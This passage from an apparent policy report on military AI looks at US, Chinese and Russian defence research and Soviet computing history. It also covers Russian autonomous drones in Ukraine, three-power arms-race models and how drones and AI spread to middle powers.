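College enrolment more than doubled, from about 3.6 million in 1959 to 8 million in 1969. The act can explain only part of this, because the large generation born after the war was also reaching college age. Flattau, Bracken and colleagues (2005), in *The National Defense Education Act of 1958*, conclude that the four main programmes they studied "contributed to general upward trends" and helped students from a wider range of incomes to finish college. The missile gap that frightened Congress did not exist, but the extra graduates were still useful to the country.

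### The break over Vietnam

By the late 1960s many students and professors objected to military research because of the Vietnam War. In April 1969 students occupied an electronics laboratory at Stanford that did secret work. In August 1970 a bomb aimed at an Army mathematics centre at the University of Wisconsin killed a physicist who had nothing to do with the centre.

Some universities gave up their most controversial laboratories. Stanford separated from the Stanford Research Institute in 1970. In 1973 MIT did the same with its Instrumentation Laboratory, which had designed guidance systems for the Apollo spacecraft and submarine missiles. Both laboratories continued military work as independent organisations, and MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory.

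In late 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Pentagon from paying for research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Physics Today (1970) reported that the Pentagon angered Senator Mike Mansfield by replying that it had long supported only relevant research. Congress softened the wording a year later. Most contracts active at Stanford in February 1971 predated the amendment and already met its test, according to *Department of Defense R&D in the University*.

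The amendment may therefore have changed little, but the political pressure behind it had large effects. Gross, Sampat and Zhang (2026), in *Retreating from Science*, find that Pentagon funding for university research fell by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered. Universities then had fewer scientists, trained fewer PhDs and produced less research. Young scientists who had Pentagon money in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave, often for industry. Fewer new PhDs went into the defence industry. In the fields most affected, defence patents that drew on science rose at first and then declined.

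AI was largely an exception. The National Research Council found that DARPA's funding for the three main university laboratories hardly fell, although DARPA's managers wanted more reports and quicker results. But DARPA moved money out of robotics after a critical British review in 1973 prompted an American one. When DARPA's AI spending grew again in the 1980s under Strategic Computing, about 60% of that programme's funds went to industry.

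### American universities today

The leading AI models now come almost entirely from companies, and few universities can afford the chips needed to build them. Of 95 notable models released worldwide in 2025, companies built 87, universities built one, and five were joint projects, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

Universities still supply many of the ideas and most of the people. Three researchers at the University of Toronto created the image-recognition program that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, and Google hired all three within months. The table shows where new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada have gone, according to survey figures in the Stanford HAI report.

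| First job | 2010 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 76 | 280 | 288 |
| Universities | 72 | 79 | 145 |
| Government | 6 | 3 | 9 |

Industry's share fell from 77% in 2022 to about 65% in 2024, and nearly all the growth in those two years went to universities. These figures do not support the common fear that companies are leaving universities with few AI experts, but the survey covers only a few hundred people a year and does not show whether companies hire the best of them. Government hired only nine, so the Pentagon has to get most of its new AI expertise through contractors and suppliers.

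American universities spent about $109 billion on research in fiscal year 2023. The federal government paid for about 55% of it, and roughly a seventh of the federal money came from the Pentagon.

That support has become less certain. Brookings' *The end of the endless frontier?* (2025) warned that proposed federal cuts threatened the partnership between government and universities, though Congress rejected most of the cuts for 2026. Robbins and Warbrick, in *The quiet cut to US defense innovation*, say that the United States could lose an old advantage over China because of new Pentagon limits on university research. They work for a group that lobbies for research universities, but the experience of the 1970s gives their argument some support. If those years are a guide, the loss would appear slowly, as a shortage of trained people.

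### The Seven Sons and the Chinese Academy of Sciences

China's closest equivalents to the Cold War laboratories are the "Seven Sons of National Defence", seven public universities that work closely with the armed forces and answer to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) reported in 2019 that just under 30% of their graduates who found jobs went into the defence sector, more than 10,000 people a year. This supply of engineers probably matters more to the Chinese military than any single project.

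The Seven Sons won 114 AI-related military contracts in the 2023 and 2024 notices that McFaul and colleagues collected. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an won 33 of these, including one worth almost $700,000 to design and test an algorithm. Harbin Engineering University won one for software that lets a swarm of underwater drones keep its formation while reorganising for a new task. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a large network of state research institutes, won 92 contracts worth at least $19.8 million.

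Other research institutions, mostly civilian universities, won slightly more contracts than the Seven Sons and the academy combined. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15, and Tsinghua University won seven. One of Tsinghua's was for software that generates virtual targets for drones, possibly to test their targeting systems. These contracts were for applied work, whereas DARPA gave MIT's AI researchers much more freedom in the 1960s.

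The research institutions' known total was only $43.4 million over two years, compared with more than $1 billion a year at Lincoln Laboratory alone. But more than a third of their notices gave no value, and the data exclude ordinary state funding, so they cannot show the full size of China's military research at universities.

A report summarised by CSET found that six Chinese universities had ties to state-sponsored hacking groups. These ties ranged from recruitment to running cyber operations.

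### Russian institutes and emigration

Russia inherited strong technical institutes from the Soviet Union. Sergei Korolev, who led the early Soviet rocket programme, studied at what is now Bauman Moscow State Technical University. The Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology sends its older students to work in research institutes and design bureaus, so many of them know their future employers before they graduate.

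In 2018 Russia's defence ministry opened Era, a technology park at Anapa on the Black Sea, to connect military research with universities and companies. Conscripts with technical degrees can serve in its laboratories, and AI is one of its subjects. The ministry planned for about 2,000 people to work there. There is little public evidence that Era has given the army anything important. Companies such as ZALA made the best-known Russian attack drones used in Ukraine.

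The war has also driven specialists abroad. In December 2022 the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said that about 100,000 IT specialists were outside the country, roughly 10% of the industry's workforce, and that 80% of them still worked for Russian companies. He had reason to play down the loss, though some specialists have since returned. Those working remotely can maintain a bank's website far more easily than they can work on secret military software.

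The Russian government has made research less attractive for those who stayed. In 2022 and 2023 it arrested three specialists in hypersonic flight from one institute in Novosibirsk on treason charges. Their colleagues protested the arrests in an open letter, saying the institute had repeatedly checked the men's publications and talks for secrets. Scientists who fear prison even for approved talks have good reason to avoid foreigners or leave the field.

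### Does openness help rivals?

Many American politicians worry about the opposite risk, that their universities train people who will then work for the Chinese military. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, tested part of this claim. Among 675 researchers who had papers accepted at a leading AI conference in 2019, they found 100 who had first degrees from Chinese universities and were studying or working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

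This agrees with an earlier CSET finding that nine out of ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in the United States through 2018 stayed for at least five years. In a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, Simon (2026) calls this America's "capture effect" and argues that restrictions are weakening the United States more than China.

However, an average can obscure the importance of individual researchers. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who went to China, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. The sample also excludes researchers who never came to the United States. At the same conference in 2022, American institutions accounted for 42% of leading authors, down from 59% in 2019, while China's share rose from 11% to 28%. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers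 moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, including an 80% fall in the last year. The United States may therefore lose its advantage even if it keeps nearly everyone it attracts.

Joint research is harder to judge. The 2023 edition of Stanford's AI Index found that American and Chinese institutions wrote more AI papers together from 2010 to 2021 than those of any other pair of countries, though growth had nearly stopped by 2021. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that the two countries' institutions still collaborate. In September 2024 a committee of the US House of Representatives found about 8,800 publications that American researchers funded by the Pentagon or intelligence agencies had written with Chinese co-authors, many of them from China's defence research institutions. McFaul and colleagues report that the University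 of Michigan then ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong, and Berkeley ended its own with Tsinghua.

A published paper is available to Chinese engineers whether or not a Chinese scientist helped to write it. A co-author also gains tacit knowledge, which is valuable but hard to measure. The committee's count shows contact with military institutions but doesn't measure how much that contact improved any weapon.

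The evidence of transfers through people is stronger. ASPI found in 2018 that the Chinese military had sent more than 2,500 of its scientists and engineers to study abroad since 2007, and that some had hidden their military ties. In 2022 the American company Strider Technologies identified at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and later returned to China, where some did research relevant to hypersonic missiles, submarines and drones.

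These cases justify checking individuals and their employers, especially when a foreign army is paying for the visit. They are weak grounds for keeping out Chinese students in general, most of whom stay if they can. Checks have become harder as the Chinese military has turned to more suppliers. Of the 51 universities that won at least two AI contracts in the CSET data, ASPI rated 14 as medium or low risk in its public tracker and did not list eight others. East China Normal University, which ASPI rated low risk, won five contracts.

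The case of Qian Xuesen is a warning against excessive security restrictions on foreign scientists. Qian came from China in 1935 to study at MIT, moved to the California Institute of Technology, and helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He advised the US military on rockets during the Second World War and applied for American citizenship in 1949. In 1950 the FBI accused him of having belonged to the Communist Party, which he denied, and he lost his security clearance. When he then tried to leave for China, officials detained him and kept him under surveillance for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. In 1955 the United States deported him during talks over American airmen held in China.

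A year later Qian took charge of China's new missile research academy. In October 1966 China launched a missile with a live nuclear warhead across its own territory. China would probably have built such missiles without him, since the Soviet Union supplied a rocket to copy and, until 1960, engineers to explain it. But Qian was one of the few people in China who knew how to organise a large research programme.

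Supporters of restrictions can point out that American universities taught Qian much of what he knew, but he had wanted to stay and began trying to leave for China only after the government turned on him. Chinese researchers face similar pressure now. Sheehan and Zhuang describe visa delays and prosecutions that often collapsed, and cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of researchers who identified as Chinese felt racially profiled by the US government. China has many more AI researchers today than it had rocket engineers in 1955, so gaining one more matters less, unless that person can build and lead a laboratory as Qian did.

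## Is Russia's position today like that of the Soviet Union?

In most comparisons with the Cold War, China takes the Soviet Union's place as the main challenger. But Russia inherited the Soviet warheads, research institutes and military academies. Soviet officers were among the first to describe computerised warfare, but Soviet industry could not supply the computers, and Russia may have inherited that weakness too.

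### Copying IBM

Soviet engineers began by designing good computers of their own. A team under Sergei Lebedev had the first one running in Kyiv by 1951, and his BESM-6 of the late 1960s came close to the best Western computers. But factories built only a few hundred BESM-6s, and the country's many types of computer could not run each other's programs.

IBM had solved that problem in 1964 with the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that all ran the same programs. *How IBM Won* (Bodrova and Kalinov, 2025) uses declassified archives to show that Soviet leaders accepted in 1967 that they were still falling further behind. They chose to copy the American machines and ignored other proposals from leading scientists. Bodrova and Kalinov blame ministries that put their own interests first, and leaders who did not grasp how much the computer industry mattered.

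Copying meant that the machines could run existing programs, but it also guaranteed a delay. The first copies, known as Ryad, reached customers around 1972, eight years after IBM announced the original and two years after it announced the successor. According to *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017), planners hoped to have 35,000 in use across the Soviet bloc by 1980, but factories made only a little over 15,000 in three decades. A 1978 survey, *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers*, judged the machines backward by Western and Japanese standards but of considerable economic and political importance.

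### Glushkov's network

In 1962 Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician in Kyiv, began planning OGAS, a computer network that would help run the whole Soviet economy. A centre in Moscow would connect to as many as 200 centres in other cities, and through them to some 20,000 local terminals. Glushkov put the cost at 20 billion roubles over 15 years. The Soviet leadership refused to fund it in 1970, and a Communist Party congress the next year approved only additional local systems. American researchers had connected the first computers of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, in 1969.

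Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation*, attributes the failure of OGAS, the proposed Soviet national computer network, more to competition among government agencies than to excessive centralisation. The finance ministry did not want a rival body to control the network, while American researchers cooperated with the help of well-managed government subsidies. Gerovitch (2008), in *InterNyet*, follows the proposals through the same bureaucracy and stresses the politics of information. A network that gave Moscow every factory's figures would have weakened the officials who reported them.

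Another explanation is OGAS's design. Times Higher Education's review of Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation* describes OGAS as complex and rigidly directed, and suggests that the more flexible ARPANET put an end to it. That is doubtful, because the ARPANET connected only about a dozen sites when the Soviet leadership rejected OGAS.

Soviet engineers could build networks. In 1961 they used linked radars and computers to shoot down a missile warhead in a test, and they later built Perimeter, the semi-automatic nuclear launch system. Each of those projects had a single powerful customer, while OGAS needed the cooperation of dozens of ministries. This supports the explanations of Peters and Gerovitch, which are largely compatible, though the enormous cost of OGAS probably also contributed to its failure.

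### Ogarkov's revolution

Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov was chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984, while American planners were working on the offset strategy's deep strikes, as Adamsky's *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution* explains. Ogarkov and his colleagues saw the start of a general change in warfare. Their central idea was the reconnaissance-strike complex, in which sensors find a target, computers relay its position, and an accurate weapon hits it within minutes. In 1984 Ogarkov wrote that such technology could make conventional weapons at least ten times as destructive, bringing their effect closer to that of nuclear weapons, according to CSBA's *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*.

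Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's office for long-range assessments, recalls in the foreword to CSBA's *The Military-Technical Revolution* that the Americans were building these weapons but thinking less than the Soviets about their implications. Because the Soviets seemed so worried, his office concluded that the United States should invest more in such weapons to worry them further.

Ogarkov knew that his country could not keep up. He reportedly told the American journalist Leslie Gelb that small children in the United States played with computers, while the Soviet defence ministry did not have one in every office. The problem was in civilian industry, so the armed forces had a reason to support civilian reform. *Gorbachev's Economy*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine in 1988, described a study whose editors thought the military had accepted Mikhail Gorbachev's modernisation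 programme because it expected to benefit in the long run.

### Announced weapons and recovered ones

Russian companies also make ambitious claims about AI. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) checks some of these claims against recovered drones, Russian online channels and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers. A timeline in Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine has changed* covers the long-range Shahed drones, which Russia calls Geran.

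| System | Russian claim | Evidence from the war |
|---|---|---|
| Kronshtadt's drone swarm | One aircraft directs up to ten small drones (2021) | No sign of use |
| Lancet attack drone | Better target recognition, and hits on fast sea drones | Wide use, but Ukrainian specialists think a person steered a well-known attack on a sea drone |
| Molniya attack drone | Completes its attack if jamming cuts the radio link | Mass use, with about 2,200 launches of one model in September 2025 |
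| Geran long-range drone | The new Geran-4 finds and strikes targets by itself (2026) | An earlier type with a camera, an AI module and a radio link, confirmed in June 2025 |

Molniya's machine vision is simple. An operator picks a target, and the program follows a moving patch that stands out from its background, without identifying it as a tank or a tractor. The drone started at about $300, compared with roughly $50,000 for a Lancet. Volunteers designed it in garage workshops, and the state paid for mass production after it had worked in combat. Kronshtadt, which depended on state contracts, was reportedly close to bankruptcy by August 2025.

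The V2U is more autonomous. Ukrainian analysts found that it contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small American computer made for robots, and a freely available type of image-recognition program. V2Us recovered in June and July 2025 still had modems. Those recovered that October and November had no means of contacting an operator, so there was no link to jam. Bondar concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat.

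The evidence for other claims about the V2U is weaker. Painted marks on the wings may help the drones recognise each other and fly as a group, but Bondar treats this as an inference. In May 2025 seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route, circled over vehicles and civilians, and attacked. The drones recovered in the next two months had modems, so a person may have directed that attack.

The evidence is better for a strike on 6 July 2026, when a Molniya drone killed three civilians at a fuel station in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian experts told The New York Times why they think the drone chose its own target, and Kun.uz's *Toʻliq sunʼiy intellekt boshqaruvidagi Rossiya droni Ukrainada 3 nafar tinch aholini oʻldirgan* (2026) relays their reasons. Drones of this kind carried cameras but no antenna for an operator. About six flew together, and none sent radio signals back to base. Investigators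 also found a Jetson Orin computer with unencrypted recognition code that they could read, according to Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*.

The drone's victims were a 19-year-old student and two men in their forties. Ukrainian officials have an interest in presenting Russian weapons as reckless, but a missing antenna is physical evidence that others can check. It shows that nobody could steer the drone at the end of its flight, but not how well the program could tell a military target from a civilian one.

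### The Rubicon centre and command software

In August 2024 Russia's defence ministry founded Rubicon, a drone centre that both fights and trains other units. It took in experienced volunteer formations and specialised in destroying the antennas and supply routes that Ukrainian drone crews depend on. Rubicon grew from 1,450 people in 2025 to about 5,000 in 2026, which diluted the quality of its recruits and strained its supplies, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026). Sokolov, in *Rubicon Reveals Limits of Russia's Drone Centralization*, argues that the Russian system can mobilise resources quickly but struggles to keep innovating.

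The contrast between central plans and frontline tools is sharper in command software. Russia's defence ministry began work in the early 2000s on a network to connect every sensor, headquarters and weapon, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*. A tactical version was used in exercises in 2016 but proved unreliable and vulnerable to jamming. In August 2025 the ministry announced another system, Svod, with field trials due that autumn. CSIS blames the delays on Soviet-era institutes that still collect requirements on paper questionnaires, and on the many organisations that share responsibility for the data. The Soviet OGAS project met much the same obstacle.

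An unknown developer produced Glaz/Groza, artillery software that Russian units were using widely by August 2025. A drone operator marks a target, and the software sends its coordinates to a tablet, which calculates how to aim the gun. After the first shell lands, the operator marks the impact so the tablet can correct the aim. The process now takes minutes instead of hours. The system is a small reconnaissance-strike complex of the kind Ogarkov described, built largely from commercial drones, tablets and laptops.

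### Foreign chips and foreign models

Bondar counted 705 parts relevant to AI in the drones listed in a Ukrainian intelligence database. American companies made 57% of the processors, 69% of the memory and 38% of the sensors. Chinese companies made less than 9% of all the parts. The figures are based on where each part's maker is headquartered, not on who sold it. The Jetson Orin is not officially sold in Russia, but buyers can get it through resale markets, according to Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*.

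Russia has its own language models, including those of the state-controlled bank Sberbank and the internet company Yandex, and in February 2026 President Putin tasked a new commission with promoting domestic ones. But military developers mostly adapt foreign open-weight models, such as the American Llama, the French Mistral and the Chinese Qwen and DeepSeek. Russian specialists rate the military's image recognition as tested or ready for use, but its language processing as experimental.

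Russia's planned computing capacity is also too small for a serious attempt at frontier models. The national strategy sets a target of one exaflop, or 10¹⁸ operations a second, by 2030. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy all of that capacity for just over three years. This comparison is rough because such targets sometimes count high-precision calculations, and computers perform the less precise calculations used in AI faster. But even if Russia's capacity for AI were ten times the target, it would still be far behind.

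Adapting foreign AI models resembles the Soviet decision to copy IBM computers, but it is much faster. The Ryad copies took eight years to appear, whereas a Russian engineer can download a new open-weight model on the day of its release. In hardware, the Soviet Union could at least make its own inferior computers, while Russia's best drones depend on parts that other countries could try harder to withhold.

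### Soviet habits or wartime learning?

One reading of this record is that Russia is repeating the Soviet pattern of good theory and weak industry. Kronshtadt's swarm and the ministry's command network fit this reading well. Another is that the war has made Russia a fast adapter with experience that neither rival has, which fits Molniya and Glaz/Groza. In both cases practice came before theory, and the volunteers had a working tool before the ministry had a doctrine for it. Ogarkov's officers, by contrast, had a theory but lacked the equipment.

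Dubow (2026) takes the second view in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, describing Russia as a laggard in frontier models that is becoming a leader in narrow military uses. This description rests on real experience, since Russian commanders have been collecting drone footage and strike results to train AI since 2025. Chinese experts said their own forces lacked this kind of data. The American war with Iran also produced combat data, but against an enemy that could not jam and adapt as Ukraine does.

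But Ukraine has the same experience, and Russian military scholars admitted in early 2025 that their forces were 1.5 to 2 years behind it in drone-management software. Russia's strength is copying what works and producing it in large numbers, but this has not brought victory. CSIS's *Russia's Cap on Partner Aid* (2026) describes Russian setbacks despite Chinese, Iranian and North Korean help, and discusses whether Russia can make full use of it.

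The second reading is therefore the better guide to cheap drones and related software, while the first is the better guide to systems that need many organisations to cooperate. Tsarist Russia had a similar split, with good submarines but poor field telephones. American planners should expect Russia to quickly field more drones like the V2U, but can be more sceptical when Moscow announces a network that links its whole army.

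### Three unequal powers

In Richardson's equations, a third rival can make a stable arms race unstable. In the stable two-state example (k = 0.3, a = 0.5), each state wants 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 more units of arms for every unit its rival adds, so the increases die away. With three such states, each wants 2 × 0.3 / 0.5 = 1.2 more units when both its rivals add one, so all three would arm without limit.

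The result changes again if two of the three are friends and react only to the third. Let x be the spending of the state that faces both, and y the spending of each friend, in billions of dollars. The race then settles where

0.5x = 0.3 × 2y + 20

0.5y = 0.3x + 20

This gives x = 314 and y = 229, compared with 100 each for the original pair. Friendship between two rivals stops the runaway, but the third state bears the largest burden. From the 1960s that state was the Soviet Union, which had to prepare for war with both the United States and China. The third state is now the United States.

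Equal limits are also harder for three states to agree on than for two. Two states can accept the same number of warheads, but if each of three insists on having as many as the other two combined, no set of numbers works. If the three arsenals are x, y and z, the first two states' demands are x ≥ y + z and y ≥ x + z, and adding these inequalities shows that z cannot be more than zero.

Judging by SIPRI's figures for 2025, Russia's economy is about a twelfth the size of America's at market exchange rates, whereas American intelligence estimated that the Soviet economy was roughly half the size of America's. But Russia still matches America in nuclear warheads, and China has fewer than either. Russia therefore has little hope of matching the other two in AI and a strong motive to keep nuclear weapons at the centre of any bargain.

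Russia is a weak third power, but it can still gain from the competition between the United States and China. Chinese companies publish open-weight models partly to win users from American companies, and Russian officers can use those models. Russia can also obstruct agreements, as it did at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. A deal on military AI between the United States and China would not bind Russia, which gives both countries a reason to include exceptions for themselves.

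### Dependence on China

China matters to Russia more as a route for parts made elsewhere than as a maker of parts. According to Bondar, restricted Western chips have reached Russia mainly through China since 2022. Chinese companies also supply motors and batteries for drones, and Defence Blog's *New report tracks Russia's growing combat ground robot fleet* traces parts for Russia's ground robots mainly to China. Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company, has worked with Russian universities and Sberbank. Russia's other suppliers are less important. They include Indian companies that reportedly sold it servers containing $300 million worth of Nvidia chips.

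China and Russia share less in military AI than this trade might suggest. Their officials discussed doctrine for military AI in February 2024, but there is little public evidence that they are developing such weapons together. China can learn from the war in Ukraine without a formal exchange with Russia. T2COM (2025), a US Army command, describes Ukraine as a battlefield laboratory for China, Iran and North Korea. Russia also resists limits on fully autonomous weapons, while China says it supports such limits.

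Americans who hope to separate Russia from China often cite the Sino-Soviet split. The Soviet Union was then the senior partner and had helped China with factories, rockets and nuclear research. In 1959 it refused to give China a sample atomic bomb, and in 1960 it withdrew its experts. Chinese and Soviet troops fought on the border in 1969. President Richard Nixon visited Beijing in February 1972, three months before he signed the first SALT agreements in Moscow.

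China and the Soviet Union split over the leadership of world communism, a disputed border and China's resentment of Soviet control. Russia and China no longer compete to lead world communism, and they settled the border by treaty in the 2000s. Russia may well resent its dependence on China, but it is fighting a long war and would lose its main source of chips if it broke with Beijing. China had much less to lose in 1960, when it was at peace and the Soviets were already withholding the technology it most wanted.

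## How does military AI reach middle powers?

Russia's most autonomous drones run on American chips and borrowed software, and most other countries also have to get at least part of their military AI from abroad. Many of these countries are middle powers, which rank below the United States, China and Russia but have enough money and industry to build or buy advanced weapons. Earlier weapons reached middle powers at very different speeds, depending largely on whether anyone would sell them.

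### Battleships, bombs and drones

| Weapon | First in service | Countries that acquired it | Main route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnoughts, including battlecruisers | 1906 | 9 when war began in 1914, 13 by 1920 | Home shipyards for great powers, foreign ones for most others |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | 5 by 1964, 10 by 2006 | National programmes, often with some foreign help |
| Armed drones | 2001 | 3 by 2010, 21 by 2019 | Imports, more from China than anywhere else |

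Brazil ordered two dreadnoughts from British yards and had the first in service in January 1910, years before France, Italy or Russia had one. Brazil had more trouble running the ships than buying them. In November 1910 its sailors mutinied against flogging and seized both ships. During the First World War Brazil offered them to the British fleet, but Britain declined because they were in poor condition and lacked modern equipment for aiming their guns.

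The Ottoman Empire had ordered two battleships from British yards and paid for them partly with public donations. Britain seized both for its own navy in early August 1914. Germany supplied a battlecruiser in their place, and within three months the Ottomans were at war with Britain, though they had already signed a secret alliance with Germany.

No government is known to have sold a finished nuclear weapon. France helped Israel build its reactor at Dimona, and China reportedly gave Pakistan a bomb design, but Israel and Pakistan still needed large programmes of their own. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Only ten countries have built it, and one of them, South Africa, dismantled its six weapons. Several countries that could have built one, such as Sweden, decided against it, so technical ability alone is a poor guide to how far a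 weapon will spread.

Armed drones spread much faster. The political scientists Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann found that only the United States, Britain and Israel had them before 2011. Another 18 countries had acquired them by 2019, and 11 of those bought from China. Washington had turned down many customers, partly because of an international agreement on missile technology that China had never joined. Turkey later became a leading seller, and more than 30 countries have bought its TB2 drone. Israel exports attack drones such as the Harop, which Azerbaijan used against Armenian forces in 2020. American companies therefore lost sales because of Washington's restraint, which did little to stop the spread.

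Most of the drones in this count were remotely piloted, so they are a precedent for military AI more than an example of it.

### Adoption capacity

Brazil discovered that a country can buy a weapon without being able to use it well. Horowitz calls a military's ability to do both its adoption capacity. This depends on whether the military can pay for an innovation and make the organisational changes it requires. Those changes are hardest when they disrupt what a service regards as its main job or threaten its highest-status members, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

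Expensive military technologies tend to favour rich countries, while those that require deep reorganisation can favour newcomers. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* gives the example of the aircraft carrier, which Britain invented in 1918. The Royal Navy was the world's best at fighting with battleships, so at first it wanted carrier aircraft mainly to spot targets for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned carriers into floating airfields. The Soviet Union tried for decades to operate carriers this way and failed.

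Applied to military AI, the theory gives three different forecasts.

| | Cost | Change in organisation | Likely adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed drone | From a few hundred dollars to tens of millions | Small for a few drones, large for a force built around them | Almost any military |
| Decision-support system | Moderate, with continuing fees | Large, since units must share data and trust the results | Well-organised militaries, including small ones |
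| Frontier model | Very high to train, low to run | Small for office work, large for planning operations | Very few builders, many users |

Adding autonomy to a drone can be cheap. Horowitz points out that an American MQ-9 that flew itself would look the same as one flown remotely, because only the software would differ. But an air force that replaced most of its jets with such aircraft would be asking its pilots to give up their careers.

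Horowitz thought in 2018 that Maven would be easy to adopt because sorting drone footage threatened no important group of officers. That was reasonable for Maven as it was then. A system that ranks targets for a whole headquarters is much harder for officers to adopt, because they have to open their records to other units and sometimes accept a program's output over their own judgement.

The gap in cost between building AI and using it is widest for frontier models. The training run described earlier in connection with arms control needed about 29,000 chips. At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, they would cost $870 million before buildings, electricity or staff. By contrast, a single server can run DeepSeek's R1. The model's 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, and a server with eight 141-gigabyte chips can hold 1,128 gigabytes. Almost any middle power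 can afford a few such servers.

Demand for military AI will also vary among countries. Horowitz expects rich countries with small populations or high wages to be especially interested, because AI lets them replace soldiers with machines. South Korea is a clear example because its armed forces shrank from about 560,000 people in 2019 to 450,000 in 2025 as fewer young men reached military age.

### The difficulty of copying

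A country that cannot buy a weapon may try to copy it. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that this has become much harder since the age of the dreadnought. Before 1914 Germany could match British battleships because its steelworks and shipyards already had most of the necessary skills. So many parts of a modern fighter have to work together that its makers need years of testing to find the faults, and much of what they learn is tacit knowledge. An American F-35 has more than 300,000 parts, according to Horowitz.

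The Gillis' main evidence is China's J-20 stealth fighter. China spied extensively on American aircraft, but engineers cannot learn from stolen drawings how to make a turbine blade that survives the heat of an engine. The J-20 entered service in 2017, about 12 years after the American F-22, and at first used Russian engines.

In 2016 they had made a similar argument about drones, expecting that the need for bases, communications and trained crews would slow their spread. Simple armed drones still spread quickly. The argument has been more accurate for large stealthy drones, which very few countries operate.

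This difficulty applies only partly to software. A copy of a trained model works exactly like the original, and whoever downloads it does not need to know how the developer trained it. But building the next version or adapting a model to a new battlefield takes the same kind of unwritten experience as building an engine. A copy of a decision-support system such as Maven would also lack the original's sensors and data. The Gillis' argument is therefore strong for networks that link a whole force and weak for a drone that has to recognise a truck.

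### Five middle powers

| Country | Builds | Buys | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Attack drones, guidance modules, the Delta command system | Chips, motors, batteries, satellite service | American companies and intelligence, Chinese parts |
| Israel | Targeting software, attack drones | Cloud services, combat aircraft | The American government and American companies |
| Turkey | Armed drones and their cameras | Chips and some engines | Foreign makers of those parts |
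| United Arab Emirates | Drones, language models | Chinese drones, American AI chips | American export licences |
| South Korea | Weapons, robots, memory chips | American AI chips and aircraft | The American alliance |

Ukraine has more experience with military AI than any other middle power. Kateryna Bondar estimated in 2025 that AI guidance in the last part of the flight could raise a small drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need about seven drones per hit without guidance and fewer than two with it. These estimates don't come from controlled tests, but they explain why guidance modules spread. Ukraine also created a separate military branch for drones in 2024, so its drone officers do not have to compete with pilots for promotion. Under Horowitz's theory, this would greatly reduce the organisational difficulty of adopting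 drones.

In the Chatham House paper *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, Bego (2026) cautions against exaggerating the autonomy of Ukraine's weapons, because AI mostly helps Ukrainian pilots lock on to targets and get past jamming. Even so, Gulf states and the American military called in Ukrainian specialists in March 2026 to help defend against Iranian drones. Ukraine is vulnerable because it depends on its suppliers. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with it for about a week during a political quarrel.

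Israel uses AI heavily to choose targets. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants and that officers often spent about 20 seconds checking a name before a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the tool as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Many Israeli technology workers have served in the armed forces, which helps explain why the country's AI industry ranks seventh in the world by one measure Bego cites, though its economy ranks 29th.

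Israeli intelligence relied partly on computing owned by American companies. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off certain cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft had enforced its own terms against a close American ally during a war, although the unit could look for another supplier.

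Cutting off supplies can also speed up local production, as it did in Turkey. In October 2020 Canada suspended exports of the cameras that Turkey's TB2 drone used to aim its weapons, because Azerbaijan was flying the TB2 in its war with Armenia. The Turkish company Aselsan soon supplied a replacement. Turkish firms also make weapons that are more autonomous than the TB2. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a small attack drone that its users could program to strike without a data link. The report did not establish whether any Kargu-2 had killed anyone that way.

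The United Arab Emirates bought Chinese Wing Loongs after the United States refused to sell it armed American drones. A BBC investigation attributed a January 2020 strike that killed 26 cadets in Tripoli to a Wing Loong operated by the UAE. For AI chips, the UAE has turned to the United States instead of China. G42, its leading AI company, agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

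There is much less evidence from combat for South Korea. It developed the SGR-A1, a semi-autonomous sentry gun for its border with North Korea. According to Bego, the constant threat from North Korea has let the government draw large civilian companies into arms production. South Korea also has unusual leverage for a middle power, because two of its companies make much of the memory that advanced AI chips need.

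### What a supplier can switch off

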